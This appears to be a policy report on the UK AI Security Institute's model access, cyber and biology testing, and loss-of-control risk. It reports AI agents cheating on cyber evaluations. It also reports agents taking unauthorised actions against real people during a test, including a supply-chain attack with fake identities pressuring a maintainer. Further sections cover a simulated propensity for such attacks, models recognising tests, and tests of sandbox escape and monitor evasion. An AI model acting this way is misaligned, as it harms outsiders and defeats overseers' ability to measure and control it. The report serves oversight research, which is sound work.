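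Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The decision had first appeared to be Anthropic's own, because *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its model. A senior American official told Politico that the request was meant to secure US systems before partners saw the models. In remarks that Stan reproduces, the official also said that the developers were American and that Washington applied the same policy to each new frontier model. AISI tested Mythos in April, so either the policy did not yet exist or it did not prevent that test.

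The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

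Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 32 days, since the model was already out by 9 September. The models launched on 22 September had been in use for nearly three weeks when the Cabinet Office made its announcement. AISI's tests could still help their developers fix faults, but came too late to affect the decision to release the models.

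On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI maintained strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not mention the interruption or explain whether American officials still saw new models first. AISI's access therefore seems to be working again, but it depends on the consent of both the developer and the developer's government, and good relations with the developer do not secure the government's consent.

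### Deeper access for private evaluators

On 15 October 2026, four days after the *Telegraph* report, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company said that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

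OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

A person with an employee's access could presumably see much that AISI can't, such as how a company uses its unreleased models and what has gone wrong with them. An estimate of loss-of-control risk depends on that kind of evidence. METR's publication terms are also clearer than AISI's, because the companies have announced what they may remove. Anthropic, for example, could have cut some details from METR's report but could not have stopped its publication. Readers of an AISI report don't know what the institute found but withheld for security reasons.

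The weakness of these arrangements is that the company chooses its examiners, whereas bank regulators can examine a bank without being invited. In September 2026, shortly before both announcements, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims relied entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they had selected. It proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements, the assessors may be honest but still study only what the agreement covers.

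AISI could use their reports as evidence for its own estimate. It could also ask for the same access, but this would probably be harder for a British agency to get than for an American nonprofit, because the White House recently objected to AISI seeing finished models.

### The law that Labour promised

The Labour Party once planned to make companies cooperate. In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, Peter Kyle told the BBC that the party would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory one and require developers to share their test results. Labour's manifesto for that summer's election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Mary Glindon, a Labour MP, repeats this commitment to constituents (Glindon, in *Safety of AI*).

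No such law exists. In July 2024 the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the coming session of Parliament, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. It did not introduce a bill, and the 2026 King's Speech did not propose one.

MPs returned to the subject after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI safety law and a new oversight body with enforcement powers (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

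In the Cabinet Office announcement of 12 October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, though no law required them to comply. The government also promised to consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI systems that evade human oversight. Incident reports would help analysts estimate risk by giving them events to count. The announcement did not propose giving AISI a right to test models.

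### The Commons report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed official criticism of voluntary access on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. In October it had questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, immediately before it questioned AISI. One of its prepared questions was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needed independent testing.

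Its report praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and says that voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible. But it notes that, under a voluntary system, a company can still launch a model without letting the government test it first, keep quiet about incidents, or do nothing when officials disagree with it about a model.

The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of thresholds for risk. AISI can't calculate the probability of an unacceptable outcome until someone has decided which outcomes are unacceptable. Suppose it found a 1 per cent yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack that killed 1,000 people. Without a threshold, ministers could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the risk was tolerable or an emergency. The committee wants the government to make such decisions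 and answer to Parliament for them. AISI would then estimate the risk and ministers would decide how much of it the country should accept, which is a sensible division of work.

The committee also found that the UK has no statutory power to obtain access to models and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. A power of access would let AISI demand a copy of a model and test it, but it would not let AISI check a company's claim that, say, its monitoring system catches 99 per cent of attempts to build a weapon. AISI would need the company's logs for that, including a sample of the conversations that the system had passed as harmless.

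Several other gaps concern evidence that an estimate would use. The UK does not require developers to report incidents or to produce evidence of safety before release, has too few controls on what they do with models internally, and does not protect whistleblowers enough. The remaining gaps concern what happens once the government knows of a danger. The UK lacks adequate power to halt a deployment, and has insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases and inadequate liability rules. Parliament could fill the evidence gaps first, which would help ministers judge whether they needed the stronger powers.

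Governments normally reply to a select committee report within two months, so this reply is due by 18 January 2027. In its answer of 3 December, two weeks after the report came out, the Foreign Office mentioned neither the report nor a law on access. It pointed instead to international agreement, which the prime minister has promised to pursue while the UK holds the G20 presidency.

### Compulsion, trust and jurisdiction

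One argument for making access compulsory is that, under a voluntary system, the government learns least about the developers that refuse or limit access, so an estimate based on AISI's tests could miss the most dangerous model. A company that cooperates may also lose time to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a law would impose the same delay on both. Compulsion would also give testers less reason to soften a finding for fear of losing access to the next model.

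The argument against giving AISI legal powers to compel access is that companies would tell it less voluntarily. Parliament could order a company to hand over a copy of a model, but an order is much less likely to get a worried engineer to call AISI, or to give it early warning that a model still in training has begun to behave oddly. If every conversation could lead to enforcement, companies would send lawyers to the meetings and hand over only what the law required. AISI might also have trouble recruiting researchers who want to work with developers on hard technical problems if the job became inspecting paperwork.

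This drawback is real but easy to exaggerate. Parliament could give the power to demand evidence to a separate regulator and leave AISI as a research body. It could also limit the power to companies that refuse to cooperate, so little would change for those already working with AISI. Even accurate information is a weak basis for an independent estimate if a company provides it in confidence and can stop providing it.

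Jurisdiction is the harder problem. According to the committee, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's legal reach. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is an exception. Parliament could require the other firms to have their models tested before selling them to British customers. Developers want those customers, so the requirement would have some force, but a company could respond by launching later in Britain than elsewhere. The requirement would also do little about open-weight models released abroad.

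A British law compelling access would not have secured Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so there were no British sales to which Parliament could have attached a condition. For the models launched on 22 September, a British law would have forced the companies to choose between obeying it and respecting a request from the White House. They might well have kept the models out of Britain until Washington had finished. Compulsion might, however, have overcome the refusals that MPs complained about in 2024. The autumn dispute ended after work with developers and the US government, and only an agreement with Washington could have prevented it. The committee has therefore called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK can secure in 2027.

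Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent evaluators, several of whom already use its free testing software, Inspect. They also propose that it lead research on verification, meaning technical methods for checking claims about how a company has built and tested a system. If these methods worked, a developer could prove that it had run a certain test on a certain model without handing over the model, which might reassure companies and governments that fear leaks. But the methods are at an early stage, and someone would still have to decide what companies must prove.

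For a risk estimate, the most useful British law might be one that gave AISI access to companies' usage records, even if it did not cover pre-release testing. Any company that serves British users has records of how they use its models and how often its filters stop them. Parliament has a stronger claim to those records than to an unreleased model on a server in California. AISI could combine the records with what the intelligence agencies know about attackers to estimate how often people in Britain try to misuse closed models and how often they succeed. It would still need a developer's permission to find out what the next model could do.

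## The UK institute's tests of cyber and biological capability

AISI spent much of 2026 testing whether AI models could break into simulated company networks without human help. In April the best model took over a small, weakly defended network in 3 of its 10 attempts. In December AISI reported that two newer models had taken over a much better defended network in every run they completed. Estimating cyber risk requires figures like these for an attacker's chance of success. AISI has published less on biology and chemistry, so the cyber tests show most clearly how close it has come to estimating risk.

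### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI's simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Each task tests one skill, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the needs of risk modelling inspired the ranges, because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and rarely included anyone watching for intruders.

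Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it ten attempts at a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

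The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had deliberately left a weak route through the network, given the model access and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test showed little about whether it could attack the equipment.

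OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that recent gains in cyber ability were not limited to one family of models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, but 3 of 10 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On the expert tasks, gentic.news puts GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent, although AISI had first reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview. These differences are too small to rank the two models.

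In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both ranges had therefore been solved about a month after AISI's first results on the model.

AISI's estimates of the rate of AI progress also went out of date within six months. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over three years, the first rate would multiply the length by about 23 and the second by about 200. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even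 the faster trend. Any estimate of risk over the next few years has to assume some rate of progress, so these revisions make such estimates less reliable.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route planted for attackers to find. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and left them to work out how.

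GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). As well as applying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

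*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines about a break-in "in five hours", such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

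The table gives AISI's results on its ranges, along with a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the number of runs.

| Model | Reported | Range | Successful runs | Range of plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 | 3–56% or 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
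| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 75%. The difference between 75% and 100% hardly matters to a company whose network resembles Zero Energy, since either rate would be alarming. This uncertainty matters more for The Last Ones, where ten runs per version are too few to prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at that range than the older one.

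Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not reflect how the models behave in public use. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond to an attack. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began with roughly the access an attacker would have after first breaking in.

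Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so it offered fewer ways in, though there was also less of it to get through. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

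The mistake at the start affects any estimate. If an attacker outside the company has, say, a 30 per cent chance of getting a foothold, a model that always succeeds from there has only a 30 per cent chance of succeeding overall. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can no longer use the range to tell which of two strong models is the better attacker, because both would probably succeed every time. It will have to keep paying for new ranges to see whether models are still getting better at attacks.

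### How much compute to allow

In July 2026, AISI found that measured ability rises with the compute an agent may use, which also applies to AISI's own results. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. Its success rate at that limit was 3 in 10, and the rate at ten times the limit is unknown.

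A test meant to estimate risk should match the attacker's budget. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, a criminal with $1,000 could pay for about six attempts on a network like Zero Energy, and a state agency with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000. If a model succeeds in 1 per cent of runs, a test of ten runs would record no successes nine times out of ten, but an attacker who paid $16,800 for 100 independent runs would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. On a real network, failed runs might alert the defenders long before the hundredth, so a test without defenders can't show how many attempts an attacker would get.

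Longer runs also make testing slower and more expensive. For three of the older models in its April comparison, AISI made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 with up to 100 million. AISI learned what the models could do with more tokens, but having fewer attempts made its estimates of their success rates less precise.

AISI is probably limited less by money than by the time it has to test a model before release. At the median prices, all the successful runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $7,000, a tiny fraction of AISI's annual budget of £66 million. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A typical run by the slower GPT-6 Astra would have taken nearly half of those four days. AISI can run many attempts in parallel, but it cannot find out in four days what a model would achieve in a month. It has released a tool, optstop, that it says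 stops a test once the result is precise enough and uses the compute where uncertainty is still high.

### Models that cheat

A model's score can also be too high because the model cheated, meaning it got the result the testers were looking for without doing the task as they intended. For example, it might find a copy of the answer left in the test system. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

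Suppose a model reaches the goal in 40 of 100 runs, and cheats in 10 of those 40. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the testers count cheating as success and 30 per cent if they count it as failure. If they exclude the 10 runs, it is 30 out of 90, or 33 per cent. The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have succeeded without cheating in some of those 10 runs. Analysts who use the score in a risk model need to know which rule the testers followed. If newer models cheat more often, or hide it better, the trend across models will be wrong as well as the individual scores.

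It isn't always obvious which shortcuts should count. Finding a password in an unlocked file gets a criminal into a network as effectively as discovering an unknown flaw, so a model that does this in a test has shown a useful ability, provided that real networks have such files too. If the shortcut exists only because the network is a test, the success is not evidence about real attacks. This distinction is harder to draw in Zero Energy, which has no planned route for a model to depart from. The models' extra access came from AISI's mistake, but real companies also misconfigure their networks.

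Evaluators have to check runs for cheating, but the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, far too many for a person to read closely. The compute for another run may cost a few hundred dollars, and the staff time to check it could easily cost more. AISI has built a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and choose what to investigate. AISI has also had to tighten the security of its tests after agents in one test took action against real organisations.

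### Biology and chemistry

AISI's most specific public findings on biology and chemistry are a year old. They come from its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The report found that people without expert training were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus with an AI model's help as with the internet alone. Models were up to 90 per cent better than scientists with PhDs at helping people work out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

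The report found that some safeguards had improved. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting round one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But they found weaknesses in every system they tested, and an attacker can share a successful method with others.

How much risk a fivefold increase implies depends on how many people can write a workable plan with the internet alone. If 1 per cent can, almost 5 per cent can with AI. If 15 per cent can, the figure with AI is over 70 per cent. Writing a plan is also an early step, after which a person would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Still, the result measures uplift, which makes it more useful for estimating risk than a model's score on biology questions.

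AISI's blog lists only two later posts on biology or chemistry, both from 26 October 2026 and about controls on specialised tools. One assesses open-weight models that work with proteins. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and AISI found that this worked without much damage to the models' other abilities. But further training might restore what the developer had removed. This weakness is serious in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further.

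For the other post, AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. A developer may let only approved scientists use a tool, but that restriction protects much less than the developer thinks if an agent can recreate the tool from the scientific paper that describes it.

Neither post updates the fivefold figure, although developers have released several generations of models since December 2025. AISI may have newer results that it considers too sensitive to publish. A government official might therefore be able to estimate biological risk better than outsiders can, but outsiders could not check that estimate.

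### What the "Critical" rating leaves out

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

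OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in November. AISI said on 1 December that the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models, mainly because they met the second definition. This is useful confirmation, since AISI designed its own test and ran it with its own staff. But OpenAI wrote the definition and had rated the model before AISI published.

Irregular, a company that evaluates models, reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both results can be right, because testers may disagree about how much protection makes a target "hardened". Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but it had no defenders and gave the models a head start.

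The rating would not be a probability even if everyone agreed on it. To estimate the yearly chance of serious harm from it, AISI would first have to define the harm, such as a week without working computers at ten or more hospitals. It would then need to know how many people want to cause that harm, how many of them could get a model to help, how often they would get past a real security team, and how often control of a network would lead to the harm.

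Information about safeguards would change the second of these numbers a great deal. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI also watches accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones. A single answer would also not be enough to carry out a whole attack. But AISI ran its test with the safeguards off, so the test does not measure how well they work.

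The table shows how much the missing numbers could matter. It assumes that each group makes one attempt a year.

| Missing number (all values invented) | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Groups a year that try to cause the harm with full use of the model | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt takes over a real, defended network | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that control of the network leads to the defined harm | 1% | 10% |
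| Probability of the harm in a year | 0.01% | 33% |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is compatible with both cases. The result should raise anyone's estimate of the second number, but the simulation had no defenders, so it can't show by how much.

AISI does not appear to have published a yearly probability of serious harm for any model. None of the summaries on its blog, which go back to February 2024, mentions one. It may have made such an estimate for ministers without publishing it.

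GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Sceptics can cite this, and Epoch AI, a research group, discussed the argument in its review of the evidence on Mythos. It is a fair reason to doubt claims that disaster would immediately follow the release of such a model, but it is weak evidence about rare events, since even a decade without a catastrophe would do little to settle how likely one is.

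### Likelihoods from the NCSC

Another part of the British government, the NCSC, does attach likelihoods to its judgements about AI and cyberattacks. It uses a scale on which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities, with "highly likely" meaning roughly 80 to 90 per cent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources.

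These judgements include probabilities, unlike AISI's results, but most are about trends. A hospital told that attackers are 80 to 90 per cent likely to become faster still doesn't know whether its chance of a week-long shutdown is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

The NCSC also has some of the counts an estimate would start from. Its head, Richard Horne, said in a lecture reported by Computer Weekly that it managed 200 cyber incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026. That is about 40 a month. Analysts would need to know how many caused serious disruption, but they could use the count to check whether attacks increase as models improve.

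In September, software companies were issuing security updates at record rates, but no one had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, although experts had still not seen exploitation increase in step with the flaws that companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attackers may be slower than software companies to adopt AI, or the companies may be fixing flaws before anyone can use them. These explanations imply different risks for 2027, and AISI's tests can't distinguish between them.

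The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. The NCSC did not need to estimate the yearly chance of a disaster to give this advice, which makes sense whether that chance is 0.01 per cent or 33 per cent. A minister deciding whether to seek a delay to a model's release would need an estimate, because a delay that is clearly worthwhile at 33 per cent might not be at 0.01 per cent.

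## Loss of control: what the UK institute can measure and what it tells ministers

Loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system, is probably the hardest AI catastrophe for a government to quantify. A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, as the NCSC can do with cyberattacks. In 2026 AISI recruited a team to model this risk, found that AI agents in its own tests had attacked real people, and sent the prime minister a warning.

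### A team to model the risk

AISI has written that risk models for AI agents "remain far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. The statement appears in *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a recruitment notice that closed on 8 March 2026.

The new team would write out particular scenarios in detail, such as a model that hides its real aims while its developer uses it internally, or a long cyberattack by an agent. For each scenario, they would set out the chain of causes, the assumptions, and how plausible it was given what models can do and tend to do. They would then tell AISI's testers which experiments would be most informative, and work out which scenarios remained plausible with monitoring or other protections in place. The team would also draw on the national security agencies, which outside researchers can't do.

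A risk estimate needs this groundwork. But AISI asked for judgements of plausibility, so the team could do everything in the notice without producing a probability.

AISI had not credited any blog posts to the team by late October. The closest publication to the team's subject is a May report from staff who work on model transparency. It examines how well people can oversee AI systems today and how that oversight could get worse. Geoffrey Irving, who was to advise the team, was working for another organisation by October. The team's lack of publications may mean little, because nine months is a short time to hire people, get them security clearance and finish original research. Some of the results may also be secret.

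### The parts AISI can test

People would lose control of a model only if it had certain abilities and used them against its operators' wishes, and the operators failed to notice or stop it. AISI has tests relevant to most of these conditions.

| Condition | AISI's tests | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model can operate without permission | RepliBench (2025), on whether a model can copy itself; SandboxEscapeBench (2026), on whether it can break out of a sealed test environment | Whether it would do so |
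| The model acts against its operators' wishes | Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research (April 2026); simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | How often real work gives it the opportunity |
| The operators don't notice | Attempts to get past AI companies' internal monitors (July 2026) | What the companies do when a monitor raises an alarm |
| The operators can't regain control | None on AISI's blog | How quickly a company or government could shut down many copies |

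An analyst could not simply multiply the results, even with a good figure for every row. A model that is better at copying itself is probably also better at avoiding monitors, so the conditions are likely to occur together more often than if they were independent.

### The July incident

AISI obtained some of its clearest evidence about model behaviour by accident. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in late July, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations.

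In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

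AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

The agents' activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the agent might have continued for longer if it had not used Tor.

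AISI's figures give a rate for each model. The last column is a 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the number of runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Range of plausible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

Mythos 5 clearly behaved worse than the others in this test. The intervals are too narrow, though, because they assume that the runs were independent. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. Correct instructions might have lowered the rate, although AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

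Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. This is a fair criticism of the test's design and a good reason not to expect the same rate elsewhere. But AISI had set the agents a technical puzzle, and one of them responded by deceiving a stranger without anyone suggesting it. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since the institute sells no models and had to explain an embarrassing failure of its own.

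### Causes and repairs

In August AISI attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, its own mistakes in setting up some runs, and the open internet connection. On 23 October it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the supply-chain attack. Part of the answer probably lies in how Anthropic trained the model, which AISI's researchers reportedly don't get to see, so Anthropic holds much of the evidence about why the model misbehaved. AISI said it would keep working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation and intended to have METR carry out an independent review. Anthropic also planned its own assessment of the transcripts of what the agents did.

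On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained. In August it had promised to make staff justify internet access each time, to use live monitoring that could block an agent during a run, and to add checks that each task had a legitimate solution. It was also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, so the July attacks may not have been the first.

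Dangerous tests therefore need containment something like that of a pathogen laboratory, with staff who can shut an experiment down at any hour. Money alone doesn't provide this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are far richer than AISI, yet *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that their models also hacked outside systems during tests that summer.

Containment also limits what a test can measure. The models AISI tested on Zero Energy had no internet access, which protected outsiders but took away a resource a real attacker would have. The problem is worse for loss of control, because testers want to know what an agent would do with real freedom but can't safely give it that freedom. They can build a convincing imitation of the internet, but the agent may still work out that it is being tested.

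### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

On 28 September AISI reported that it had tested models' propensity for the behaviour that caused the trouble in July, this time in simulations. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than OpenAI's previous models. Simulations let testers put each model in the same situation without endangering anyone, so this comparison between models is much fairer than the one from July.

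The result is worrying, because one might hope that developers would train such behaviour out of newer models. But it does not necessarily mean that GPT-6 Astra is more willing to break rules. A weaker model might be equally willing and fail to think of a supply-chain attack, or give up before starting one. To separate willingness from skill, testers would need to know how often each model completes the same attack when ordered to.

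A company can use AISI's comparison to decide which of its models needs closer supervision, but a minister can't use it to estimate how many such attacks to expect. As an invented example, suppose a model attacks in 5 per cent of simulations designed to tempt it, and a company gives it 10 million tasks a year. If one real task in 100,000 offers a similar temptation, the model will make about 5 attacks a year. If one in 1,000 does, it will make about 500. AISI could measure the 5 per cent perfectly and still be wrong about the number of attacks by a factor of 100, because only the company knows what tasks its agents are given.

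Anthropic's own records show how much the setting matters. After four incidents in which Claude models reached outside systems during cyber tests, the company scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no serious incidents beyond the four already known, or about one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. In AISI's July test, agents misbehaved in one of every 12 runs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and Claude's review of its own conduct could have missed something. Still, all four incidents came from evaluations built by one outside partner, where a mistake had connected the model to the internet. Averaging over millions of ordinary tasks would have hidden the problem in those evaluations, while applying their incident rate to other settings would have greatly exaggerated it.

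### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make the measured rate too low. It might also behave worse because it takes the people in the test to be fictional, which would make the rate too high. AISI could not establish when the agent in the July incident understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to think their targets were not real.

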